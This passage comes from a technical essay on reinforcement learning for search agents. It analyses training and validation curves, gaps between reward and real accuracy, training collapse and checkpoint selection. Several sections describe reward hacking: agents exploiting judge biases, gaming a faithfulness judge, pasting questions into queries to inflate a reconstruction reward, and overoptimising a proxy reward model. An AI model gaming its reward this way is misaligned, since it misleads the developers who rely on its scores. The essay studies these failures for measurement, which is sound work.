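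The rise in faithfulness is less certain, because the same 14B model supplied the reward and measured the result. The timing of the reward is another reason for caution. Xu and colleagues normally introduce it only after the first pass through the training questions. When they used it from the start, measured faithfulness reached 76.6%, but EM was only 0.433. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, though it is mild at most, since EM was no lower than without the faithfulness reward. The agent may have used its evidence more, or it may have learned to write reasoning that the 14B model scores highly. Grading both agents with a different judge would help distinguish these explanations.

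## What does it show when training and validation curves rise together?

Papers on search agents often plot training and validation curves, and treat it as a good sign when both rise and stay close. The two curves usually share a scorer, a search corpus and a set of source datasets, and differ only in whether the agent trains on the questions. Agreement between them is then evidence only that the agent's gains carry over to questions it didn't train on. To see what this leaves open, we can split the difference between the training reward and real performance on a benchmark into three gaps.

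### From the training reward to the benchmark

Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe a trained agent:

- T is its mean reward on training questions.
- V is its mean reward on validation questions.
- G is the share of validation questions that it really answers correctly.
- H is the share of questions in a held-out benchmark that it really answers correctly.

The distance from the training reward to the benchmark is then

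T − H = (T − V) + (V − G) + (G − H).

This holds for any four numbers, because V and G cancel out. The split is useful because each gap has its own causes. Suppose T is 0.60, V is 0.59, G is 0.35 and H is 0.20.

| Gap | Size | What differs between the two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Question gap, T − V | 0.01 | whether the agent trains on the questions |
| Scoring gap, V − G | 0.24 | the reward or the truth |
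| Transfer gap, G − H | 0.15 | the dataset, and often the documents and tools |

The training and validation reward curves would almost touch, at 0.60 and 0.59, even though the agent answers only 35% of the validation questions and 20% of the benchmark questions correctly. The plot shows only the question gap, the 0.01 difference between the curves. That is a fortieth of the total gap of 0.40 between training reward and benchmark accuracy.

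Gaps can also be negative. The ReSearch agent scored 20 points lower on HotpotQA by exact match than by an LLM judge, so its scoring gap would be −0.20 if the judge were always right. A negative gap can offset a positive one. If T is 0.45, V is 0.44, G is 0.60 and H is 0.40, the training reward is only 0.05 above the benchmark result, although the agent does 20 points worse on the benchmark than on the validation questions.

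Part of each gap may also have existed before training. The same equation applies to gains, which are better evidence of what the agent learned. Here is the first example again, with invented scores for the untrained model.

| | T | V | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| After training | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gain | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

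Only half of the rise in reward corresponds to more correct answers. The gap between validation and benchmark scores now looks less worrying, though, because the benchmark may just be harder. The untrained model already did worse on the benchmark than on the validation questions, and training multiplied its correct answers by about 2.3 on the validation set and 2.5 on the benchmark.

### What agreement does support

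When the training and validation curves rise together, the agent's gain extends to questions it hasn't trained on. If the agent had only memorised the answers to its training questions, the training curve would rise while the validation curve stayed flat. This matters for search agents because some recipes use only a few thousand questions, and a model with billions of parameters could plausibly memorise that many short answers.

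The conclusion depends on the validation questions being new. If the same fact appears in both sets in different words, an agent that memorised it would score on both.

### An exploit works on new questions too

One way to understand the scoring gap is to treat a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise, as Wang and colleagues do in their study of judges given deliberate flaws. The bias depends on features of the response, such as length or self-praise, and not on whether the question came from the training set. If an agent learns to write responses with those features, the average bias rises on both training and validation questions, so the curves stay together.

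The same goes for hedging under F1 and for collecting format rewards, which pay equally on both sets.

A shared search corpus has a similar effect. If documents are missing from it, answering from parametric memory earns reward on both the training and validation sets, but may work much less well on questions about obscure or recent facts.

The style of the questions can also provide a shortcut. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists small answer spaces, such as true or false, among the common sources of reward hacking. The paper also describes two reasoning tasks in which training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. Comparing training and test accuracy can reveal that kind of loophole because exploiting it doesn't improve test accuracy. But HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA have questions with two possible answers in both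 their training and validation sets, so an agent that learns to name one of the two options scores higher on both sets.

*Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that an agent could exploit on almost any question. It trains search agents without reference answers. After each rollout, a second model tries to reconstruct the user's question from the agent's queries and the retrieved text, and the reward is the similarity between the reconstruction and the original. This is meant to reward thorough searches, which should leave enough evidence to infer the question. But the agent could also paste the question into a query, which would make reconstruction easy even if the search found nothing. Pasting works equally well on questions the agent has never seen, so if the agent learned to do it, the validation curve would rise together with the training curve.

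To prevent this, An and colleagues replace the names in the queries with generic tags and leave out the final response, which often repeats part of the question. With both measures, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 60.6% on seven test sets, as graded by an LLM judge. When the second model saw the names in the queries, the average fell to 54.5%. Copying is a plausible reason for the drop, but An and colleagues don't report reward curves for that version. And when the second model saw the final response as well, accuracy rose slightly, to 56.1%, although this should have made the reward even easier to exploit.

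### In a single pass, agreement is almost automatic

Even as evidence against memorisation, curves that rise together can be weaker than they look. In each training step, the program scores the model's attempts before it updates the weights, so the first time a question comes up, the model has not trained on it, just as it has not trained on any validation question.

If both sets are random samples from the same pool and the program treats them identically, the expected difference between T and V during the first pass is zero, no matter how the agent earns its reward. Even if a model memorised every question perfectly after one update, its training and validation curves would still agree throughout the first pass, because no training question would have come up twice.

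Many runs go through their training data only about once. At 64 questions per step, even the longest runs by Jayadas and colleagues made only about one pass through MuSiQue's training set. An and colleagues trained for 300 steps with a batch size of 512. If the batch size counts questions, they used 153,600, about 91% of the 169,615 in the combined training sets of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. If it counts rollouts, they used far fewer questions.

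From the second pass through the training questions onwards, T can include whatever the agent remembers from earlier updates. If both curves stand at 0.50 after the first pass, and T then jumps to 0.56 while V stays at 0.50, the jump suggests that the agent recognises some of the questions. Curves that still agree after ten passes are evidence against memorisation. A small training set reaches its second pass quickly. At 64 questions per step, the 2,234 synthetic questions that Zhang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning would run out after 35 steps.

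Even after a single pass, a developer can test for memorisation by scoring the final agent on the training questions. This score can differ from the last points of the training curve, which come from questions the agent was seeing for the first time.

Comparing the training and validation curves doesn't account for what the model learned before reinforcement learning. If its original training data included both sets of questions, both scores will be too high, and the comparison won't reveal it.

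### Why the levels can differ without memorisation

The argument about the first pass depends on the program treating the training and validation sets identically, which it often doesn't. Training needs varied rollouts, so the model samples its text with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. For validation, developers often lower the temperature so that the model usually picks the most likely continuation.

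Suppose the correct answer is the agent's favourite on 60% of questions. With sampling, the agent gives it 80% of the time on those questions and 10% of the time on the others, for a mean of

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52.

If it always gave its favourite answer, it would score 0.60. The validation curve would then lie 8 points above the training curve, although the same agent produced both. (An and colleagues sampled training rollouts at a temperature of 1.0 and list an evaluation temperature of 0.1, but the lower figure may refer to the judge.)

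Filtering also changes the level. If developers remove easy questions from the training set but not from the validation set, T will be lower than V. Filtering can also happen during training. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) used dynamic sampling for a search agent, which discards every group in which all rollouts earn the same reward and draws new questions instead. If the program plots only the groups it keeps, the training curve leaves out questions the agent always gets right or always gets wrong.

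| | Always wrong | Always right | Mixed | Mean reward in mixed groups | Mean reward on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Late | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

In this invented run, the mean reward on all questions rises from 0.11 to 0.45, and an unfiltered validation curve would show the same rise. The filtered training curve rises only from 0.30 to 0.50. The gap between the curves therefore shrinks from 0.19 to 0.05, but memory does not cause this change.

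Scores also vary by chance. With 100 validation questions and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 points, and with 1,000 questions it is about ±3. A measured gap of 1 point between two such curves could therefore reflect no real gap or one of several points.

### Search-GRT trains on a smaller corpus

*Search-GRT* (Kumar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) interprets a higher validation reward as evidence that its agent generalises to unseen data. Its case is stronger than most because the search environment was harder in validation than in training.

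An untrained agent writes poor queries, finds nothing useful and rarely earns a reward. Kumar and colleagues therefore use guided retrieval training (GRT), which limits the search engine during training to the 300 documents in the 2018 Wikipedia most similar to each piece of reference information about a question. For HotpotQA, the reference information is the dataset's supporting passages. Natural Questions has no such passages, so they use the question joined to its answer. They apply GRT to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO and an exact match reward, and compare the result with ordinary Search-R1 training.

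GRT gave a higher training reward, especially in the first 150 steps. This alone is weak evidence of a better agent, because the questions had become easier to research. The agent could even have learned a trick that works only in the small corpus. For a question from Natural Questions, the available documents all resemble a text that contains the answer, so a name that recurs in the search results is a good guess.

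That trick should fail during validation, when the agent searched the whole 2018 Wikipedia instead of the restricted training corpus. But the validation reward was still higher than for Search-R1, which supports the claim by Kumar and colleagues that the agent does more than rely on the restricted corpus.

The same change makes the gap between the two GRT curves harder to interpret. The smaller corpus makes the training questions easier, so T could exceed V without any memorisation. To separate the effects, Kumar and colleagues would also have to score the agent on training questions with the full corpus. They report 600 training steps but not the batch size, so it's also unclear how often the agent saw each question. The run stayed within one pass over the training questions if each step used at most 282 of them. With 512 per step, it would have made about 1.8 passes.

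The scorer, however, was the same in training and validation. Exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer, so long answers and lists of guesses can't explain the gain. But an agent can raise its exact match score just by learning how the datasets phrase their answers. Search-R1 can learn the same phrasing from the same reward, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though GRT may have learned the phrasing sooner because its early rewards were denser.

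Two other measurements suggest that the agent did become better at research. Kumar and colleagues found that, at the checkpoints they tested, the GRT agent retrieved text containing a reference answer more often than the Search-R1 agent did. When the text contained one, the GRT agent was also more likely to answer correctly. However, an agent that searches more often has more chances to retrieve the answer, and Kumar and colleagues don't report how many searches each agent made.

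The final test scores are better evidence of generalisation to other datasets than the validation curve is. On the two datasets used in training, GRT scored an average of 6.1 points higher than Search-R1. On five others it scored 5.4 points higher, so most of the advantage carried over. The differences ranged from 13.8 points higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 2.8 points lower on PopQA, a set of questions about less popular facts. All seven tests used exact match and the 2018 Wikipedia, so they don't show how the agent would do with a different scorer or newer documents.

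### When the reward rises and quality falls

The scoring gap can grow because quality improves more slowly than the reward, or because quality gets worse while the reward rises. The second case is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models that followed written instructions. Developers often train such models against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to check every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model compared pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward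 models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then trained a language model against a proxy while scoring its responses separately with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold and proxy models both scored responses from the same language model, so memorised training questions can't explain why the scores diverged. A validation curve based on the proxy would presumably have kept rising too.

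Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. For reinforcement learning, the gold score relative to the starting model is approximately

R = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy model and log is the natural logarithm. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The score returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times. (The formula fails very close to the starting point.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, it gives these scores:

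| Distance d | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

The proxy score rose roughly in line with d over long distances, so a developer who saw only the proxy would think the model at d = 8 was far better than the one at d = 2, even though its gold score is slightly worse.

Random errors alone can't produce this decline. If the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then choosing responses with a higher proxy score still raises true quality, on average by half as much as the proxy score rises. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must have contributed, and they suspect responses unlike those the proxy had learned to judge. For instance, the proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, because that was true in its training data.

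Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which many training recipes include, worked much like stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score that a model could reach at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar pattern across their three model sizes. Neither comparison includes models as large as today's biggest.

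The experiment supports only a limited conclusion about search agents. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues report visually similar results for WebGPT, an early system that browsed the web to answer questions, but they give no figures. A learned reward model's mistakes depend on the responses it was fitted to, while those of exact match and F1 follow from fixed rules. The closest parallel to the experiment is an agent trained on an LLM judge's verdicts. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, so the experiment can't show how far that model's scores departed from what people wanted.

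Verma reports a more recent case with a search agent of 4 billion parameters. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts, which gave points for F1 and for answers that shared words with the retrieved passages, and deducted points for many searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. The agent could earn the word-overlap points and avoid the deductions even when its answer was wrong. Average exact match on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, when the training score was about 0.50. A validation curve that used the same five-part reward might not have shown this decline.

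This is one run, and the held-out scores are uncertain. Two later evaluations of a single checkpoint from the same project, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and about 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the discrepancy. The 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall in the run.

### Measuring what the curves leave out

Each gap needs its own additional measurement.

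| Gap | Measurement to add | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question gap | Score the final agent on training questions it has already seen, with the validation settings | Questions the model saw before reinforcement learning |
| Scoring gap | Grade the same validation answers with a different scorer, and have people check a sample | Mistakes that the scorers and the people share |
| Transfer gap | Test the trained and untrained agents on the benchmark, and change one thing at a time | Differences between the benchmark and real use |

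To measure the scoring gap, it's important to grade the same answers twice, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, so that any difference in score comes from the judging. The three stronger judges in their reference panel were still imperfect, each scoring between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with human graders that weights both verdicts equally. *Rubric Dropout* also checks the training reward, because a method can keep the gap small merely by slowing learning.

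A modest amount of human grading would be enough to find a scoring gap as large as 0.24. Suppose a judge accepts 59% of the validation answers. People check 100 accepted answers and 100 rejected ones, and find that 55 of the accepted and 6 of the rejected answers are correct. The estimate of true correctness is

G = 0.59 × 0.55 + 0.41 × 0.06 ≈ 0.35,

with a standard error of about 3 points. Repeating this for the untrained model would show how much of the gap arose during training. Checking only accepted answers would miss the correct ones that the judge rejects, which matters especially when the scorer is as strict as exact match.

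The transfer gap is harder to interpret because a benchmark usually changes several things at once. A developer can test one change at a time, first replacing the 2018 Wikipedia with the live web, then returning to the old corpus and replacing the validation questions. If accuracy falls only after the first change, the agent probably depends on the old corpus or the search tool used with it. The developer should run the same tests on the untrained model, since an equal drop in both models may only mean that the new setting is harder. The benchmark answers also need a second scorer, because a published benchmark score can have a scoring gap too.

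## Why do the curves separate, and which checkpoint should be reported?

Training and validation curves can separate when the agent memorises its training questions, training collapses, the mix of training questions changes, or the program runs the two sets of questions under different settings. These causes have different effects, and a simple test can usually distinguish them.

| Cause | Training curve | Validation curve | Test |
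|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised questions | keeps rising after the first pass | levels off or falls | Score one checkpoint on old training questions and on new ones from the same dataset |
| Collapse | falls, sometimes to zero | falls, not always at the same step | Read the rollouts, and track how probable the model finds its own correct ones |
| Harder training questions | flat or falling | keeps rising | Score every checkpoint on one fixed sample of training questions |
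| Different decoding or search limits | higher or lower than validation from the start | follows a similar path at another level | Run both sets with the same settings |

### Many questions once, or few questions often

If memorisation did serious damage, training repeatedly on fewer questions should work worse than training once on many. Zhao and colleagues compared the two using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run lasted about 700 steps of 64 questions, which amounts to five passes through 9,000 questions, three through 15,000 or one through 45,000. The table shows the average EM (%) over five test sets for the best checkpoint of each run. The last column comes from a separate experiment with the same model and batch size, which stopped after one pass through 9,000 questions, or about 140 steps.

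| Method | 9,000, five passes | 15,000, three passes | 45,000, one pass | 9,000, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 44.9 |
| GiGPO | 43.4 | 42.3 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| IGPO | 14.6 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| Tree-GRPO | 41.0 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 38.3 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the best scores as comparable across the three long settings. That is fair for Search-R1 and GiGPO, whose best scores each vary by at most 3 points across those settings, but not for the other two methods. Search-R1 did best with the fewest questions, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation were doing harm. With a single score per setting, though, a difference of 3 points could be chance.

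The size of the training set had a clearer effect on stability. With 9,000 or 15,000 questions, at least one method collapsed in the second half of training, but with 45,000, the curves for Search-R1 and GiGPO were smooth. In most cases, performance peaked in the first half of training and then declined. The one-pass column also suggests that long training added little. With a fifth of the steps, Search-R1 came within 1.4 points of its best score and GiGPO came within 0.1 of its five-pass score. IGPO did far worse with five passes than with one. Its long run probably went wrong early, since it also began with a pass through 9,000 questions.

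None of these scores shows whether the agents memorised answers, because Zhao and colleagues don't report how the agents did on old training questions compared with new ones.

They suspect that repeated questions do harm because the training signal is out of date. In another experiment, they updated the model on 16 questions at a time but varied how many questions they collected rollouts for before updating. With 512 questions, the last of the 32 updates learns from rollouts the model produced 31 updates earlier. For Qwen3-8B trained with Search-R1, average EM fell from 49.5% with 32 questions per batch to 43.1% with 512. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the table, showed no consistent decline, so old rollouts alone probably don't explain its collapses.

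### How one kind of collapse develops

Collapse takes several forms, including the answer avoidance that Xu and colleagues saw. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) traced another form step by step in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and the Search-R1 recipe, and all four collapsed within 300 steps. Well before the reward fell, problems appeared in the probability that the model assigned to its own correct rollouts.

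GRPO is supposed to raise that probability. Deng and colleagues call it lazy likelihood displacement when the probability stagnates or falls instead. This happens because correct and incorrect rollouts have a lot in common. Suppose one rollout in a group of five is correct, with an advantage of 2, and the other four are wrong, with an advantage of −0.5 each. If all five begin with the same sensible query, the update raises the query's probability with a weight of 2 and lowers it with a total weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. These effects cancel, so training doesn't make the query more probable, even though the query helped to find the answer.

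If the queries are only similar, the downward pushes can outweigh the upward ones. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so it is eight times as large for a token with a probability of 0.2 as for one with a probability of 0.9. A wrong rollout made of improbable tokens therefore has a large effect. Because the model represents similar texts in similar ways, pushing down a wrong rollout also lowers the probability of a correct one that resembles it.

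Two features of search make this more likely. First, as agents improve, even their failed rollouts tend to start well. In a run on Natural Questions, about 60% of a 3B agent's wrong rollouts by step 140 began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct rollout's search. Second, retrieved text differs from what the model would write itself, and Deng and colleagues found that the model's own text became less probable with each round of search.

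Less probable rollouts then produce larger pushes, which lower the probabilities further. In the run that Deng and colleagues describe in most detail, the probability of correct rollouts was nearly constant at first while the reward rose. Between steps 60 and 120, the probability declined slowly but the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and the reward began to fall. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update was enough to make correct rollouts less probable on more than half of the questions tested. The model eventually wrote random tokens instead of its first query.

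Response length and the share of valid searches barely changed before the collapse, so they gave no warning. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, rose slowly at first and then steeply. A developer who tracks entropy and the probability of correct rollouts can notice the problem while the reward still looks good.

To prevent the collapse, Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies to rollouts with an advantage of zero or more. When an update makes one of the model's turns less probable overall, it penalises the tokens responsible for the drop. Without the penalty, the instruction-tuned 3B model collapsed around step 200. With a penalty weight of 0.01 it collapsed around step 220, and with 0.2 it was still stable at step 500. The stable agent averaged 44.1% EM on seven test sets, compared with 33.6% for Jin and colleagues' best checkpoint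 before collapse. The 33.6% comes from Jin and colleagues' published results, so differences between the two implementations may account for part of the gap.

The experiment is good evidence that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse. It is weaker evidence that overlap between rollouts starts the fall, because the penalty would also restrain a model that was drifting for some other reason. GRPO doesn't always collapse. Jayadas and colleagues did nine runs with the same group size, learning rate, ratio limits and drift penalty, but a different model and batch size, and none diverged in up to 312 steps.

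### When the program picks harder questions

A training curve can stay flat while the agent improves if the training program keeps replacing solved questions with harder ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, train 27-billion-parameter Qwen models this way. Their tasks are coding, terminal commands and office work rather than search, but the sampling method would have the same effect on a search agent's curve.

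For most task types, the program attempts each task eight times and records the share of successes, p. Once the model has solved a task at least once, the program samples it with a weight of

w = exp(−(p − 0.25)² / (2 × 0.25²)).

A task solved in two of eight attempts has a weight of 1, a task solved in four of them has 0.61, and a task solved in all eight has 0.01. The program also reserves a fifth of its sampling for tasks the model has never solved.

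Suppose the model solves half of the weighted tasks 25% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its average success rate is 37.5%, but because the program prefers the harder half, the mean training reward is

(1 × 0.25 + 0.61 × 0.5) / 1.61 ≈ 0.34.

Later, the model solves the easier half every time and has made no progress on the harder half. Its average success rate has risen to 62.5%, but the program now hardly ever samples the tasks it has mastered:

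(1 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 1) / 1.01 ≈ 0.26.

The training reward has fallen by a quarter even though the model solves far more tasks. A validation curve on a fixed set of tasks would have risen.

Developers also change the mix of tasks by hand. In the second stage of one run, Zhang and colleagues added 10,452 tasks to the 11,086 from the first, including a new kind of coding task. A sudden change in average reward then would be weak evidence of a change in the model's skill. At step 130 of the first stage, they halved the token limit for office tasks and cut the maximum number of actions from 150 to 50, so the training curve measures performance under different conditions before and after that step.

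The mix of tasks can affect learning as well as how the curve looks. When updates rotated through the four task types, using one type at a time, the reward on office tasks dropped to zero by step 25. When every update included all four types, it remained stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that three consecutive updates on other tasks changed how the model used its tools, so the older office rollouts no longer matched its behaviour. This was a single comparison, and the explanation has not been tested.

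### The same agent under different limits

Sometimes the gap comes entirely from the test settings. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B agents with different limits on search turns, then tested each agent with several limits. The scores are average EM in percent.

| Method and training limit | Tested with 4 turns | Tested with 8 turns | Tested with 32 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, 4 turns | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 |
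| Search-R1, 8 turns | 21.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Search-R1, 32 turns | 22.1 | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| GiGPO, 8 turns | 43.4 | 43.4 | 43.3 |

The Search-R1 agent trained with eight turns loses more than half its score when the limit drops to four. It uses four turns on average when eight are available, so the lower limit probably cuts off many rollouts before they reach an answer. GiGPO's agent searches only 1.4 times per question and is unaffected. If a developer had trained the Search-R1 agent with eight turns but left the validation program at four, the validation curve would be about 23 points too low, even without memorisation.

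These studies also use different decoding settings in training and testing. Zhao and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1.0 in training and 0.6 in testing, while Jayadas and colleagues always take the most probable token in testing. Readers therefore cannot compare the level of the training reward directly with the test scores in either study.

### The best checkpoint looks better than it is

Performance often peaks early, so developers have good reason not to report the last checkpoint by default. But if they test every checkpoint and report the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck.

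Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 30%, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 31.9% on average, but that checkpoint's expected score on new questions is still 30%. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from 1.5 points for 10 to 2.0 for 30. It also grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the error.

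In practice, the errors are correlated, which reduces the selection bias. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, and all checkpoints answer the same questions, so an unusually easy test set raises all their scores. Real differences between checkpoints are not bias, and a developer should use them to choose a checkpoint.

Jayadas and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint from 18 to 31 candidates by its score on the test questions. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the scores by different amounts for different rewards. F1-only beat EM-only by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points with the three seeds, and they consider only the 6.9-point lead clearly larger than the selection effect. Part of the bias cancels when two runs are compared, because each score is the highest from its run. The remaining bias favours the run whose scores fluctuate more or that has more checkpoints.

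One of their runs shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. With seed 43, the F1-only agent's held-out EM fell steeply between steps 130 and 190, although its training reward climbed smoothly. EM then recovered and peaked at step 210. The cause of the dip is unclear. Across the nine runs, the best checkpoint came anywhere from step 100 to step 310, so no single stopping point would have suited them all.

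### How much could be chance?

Even a checkpoint chosen in advance has an uncertain score, because the test questions are a sample. If an agent answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

Researchers often test search agents on the 103 questions in GAIA that need only text. At 49% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 103), or about 4.9 points, and the 95% margin of error is nearly 10 points either way. If a developer used these questions to pick the best of 20 equally good checkpoints, its score could overstate its true accuracy by as much as 9 points, although the effect would be smaller because the checkpoints are similar and answer the same questions.

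If two agents are tested on separate samples of this size, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Testing both on the same questions is more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose the agents disagree on 21 of the 103 questions, with the first right on 14 of them and the second on 7. The first then leads by 6.8 points with a standard error of about 4.4 points, so its lead could still easily be luck.

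Zhang and colleagues give an interval of this kind for *MACO-RL*. On a coding benchmark, their sampling method scored 3.1 points higher than uniform sampling after 25 steps, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 8.5. The method was also ahead at every other checkpoint they evaluated after the start, but these checkpoints come from the same two runs, so they provide weaker evidence than independent tests would.

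More test questions reduce only this source of error. Jayadas and colleagues used 51,713 questions, yet changing the seed moved the score for the same reward by 3.0 to 5.2 points at the common limit of 180 steps. A little of that may come from Bamboogle, whose 125 questions count for a seventh of the average. At 30% accuracy, its standard error is 4.1 points, which adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the overall score. Most of the variation must come from training, and measuring it requires more training runs.

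### Selecting on one set and reporting on another

A developer can remove the selection bias by choosing the checkpoint on a validation set and reporting its score on a separate test set. Before training, the developer should decide how often to save checkpoints, which scorer to use to compare them, and which decoding and search limits to apply. If an agent could exploit the training reward, the scorer should differ from that reward. Otherwise, the checkpoint that exploits the reward most may get the highest validation score.

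The validation set must also be large enough to tell checkpoints apart. Chen and colleagues used only 100 questions to monitor ReSearch. With a set that small, a developer could easily pick a mediocre checkpoint, although that checkpoint's score on the separate test set would still be unbiased.

The developer should repeat the whole procedure with several seeds, choose a checkpoint from each run by the same rule, and evaluate only those checkpoints on the test set. Competing methods need the same number of seeds and checkpoints. Reporting the last checkpoint's score is also useful, because a method that works only if training stops before a collapse is harder to use than one that stays stable.

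Three seeds are much better than one but still leave a wide margin of error. The F1-only agents of Jayadas and colleagues scored 31.3%, 28.3% and 31.8% at the common limit. Their mean is 30.5%, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs, so the 95% interval for the mean extends 4.7 points in each direction. This interval doesn't account for the bias from choosing each checkpoint on the test questions.

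## How far do the gains carry to held-out benchmarks?

Training on one set of Wikipedia questions makes small search agents better at answering other sets. The same agents score far lower on benchmarks that require long searches of the open web, and published results often don't show whether the training helped there. The table orders held-out tests by what is new in them.

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
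|---|---|---|
| Questions | Train on MuSiQue, test on its withheld questions | Dataset, documents, search tool |
| Dataset | Train on MuSiQue, test on HotpotQA | Documents, search tool |
| Number of hops | Train on MuSiQue (two to four hops), test on Natural Questions (one hop) | Documents, search tool |
| Documents and tools | Train on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, test on the live web | Kind of question |
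| Difficulty | Train on HotpotQA, test on BrowseComp | Little more than the short answer |

The table orders tests by how much has changed, and each test usually includes the changes above it. This order doesn't predict the score. Jayadas and colleagues trained nine agents only on MuSiQue, but all of them scored lower on new MuSiQue questions than on any of six other datasets, because MuSiQue is the hardest of the seven.

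### What the benchmarks ask

The first seven datasets below form the usual question-answering suite. The sample questions are slightly reworded from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*.

| Benchmark | Typical search | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One document | When did the first tourist travel into space? |
| TriviaQA | One document | Henry VIII was born in which royal palace? |
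| PopQA | One document | Who wrote the Gemma Doyle trilogy? |
| HotpotQA | Two documents | At which public university in Illinois does Robert McKim teach religion and philosophy? |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Two to four documents | Who was the maternal grandfather of Princess Anna Elisabeth Louise of Brandenburg-Schwedt? |
| MuSiQue | Two to four documents | What is the capital of the county that contains Hickory Grove Estates, Mississippi? |
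| Bamboogle | Two documents | Which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus? |
| GAIA | Several steps on the web | How many at-bats did the Yankee with the most walks in 1977 have that season? |
| BrowseComp | A long search from vague clues | In what year did people die in an event that a monument in one of Bosnia's four largest cities commemorates, if an artist born in 1928 made the monument before 1970? |

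The agent can type the name in the MuSiQue question straight into a search engine, but the BrowseComp question names no event, monument or artist, so the agent has to guess candidates and check each one against the clues. BrowseComp has 1,266 such questions, all with short answers that are easy to check (here, 1942).

Agents tested on BrowseComp normally search the live web, which changes from day to day. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) therefore uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents instead. OpenAI's o3 model looked for web pages that support each known answer, and student annotators spent over 400 hours checking them and searching for missing evidence. The final set has 830 questions, with an average of about six supporting documents and 76 distracting ones per question. It may be somewhat easier than the original, because it leaves out questions for which neither o3 nor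 the annotators could find enough evidence.

### One training dataset, seven tests

The best agent that Jayadas and colleagues trained scored an average EM of 0.352 over the seven datasets, up from 0.092 before training. That is the highest score of nine runs, and they picked the checkpoint using the test questions. But even agents trained with the weakest reward, EM-only, averaged about three times the untrained score.

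Six of the seven datasets, all except MuSiQue, were new to the agent. Jayadas and colleagues give the untrained model's score only as an average, but the figures still set a lower limit on the transfer. The best agent scored 0.161 on MuSiQue, so it can't have gained more than that there. Its scores on the other six datasets must then have risen by at least 0.276 on average, so memorised MuSiQue answers can't be the main source of the improvement.

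Much of the improvement may come from learning to finish and format an answer, though. At the start of training, only about 28% of rollouts ended with a valid answer, and about 4.65% matched the reference, or 17% of those that finished. At the best run's peak, 21.9% of training rollouts matched, and by the end nearly all of them finished. The share of matches therefore rose by a factor of

21.9 / 4.65 ≈ 4.7 ≈ 3.5 × 1.3,

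where 3.5 is the increase in finished rollouts and 1.3 is the increase in accuracy among them. This is only a rough split. The untrained model probably finished the easier questions more often, which would make the second factor too small. The calculation also uses training questions, and the balance may be different on the six new datasets.

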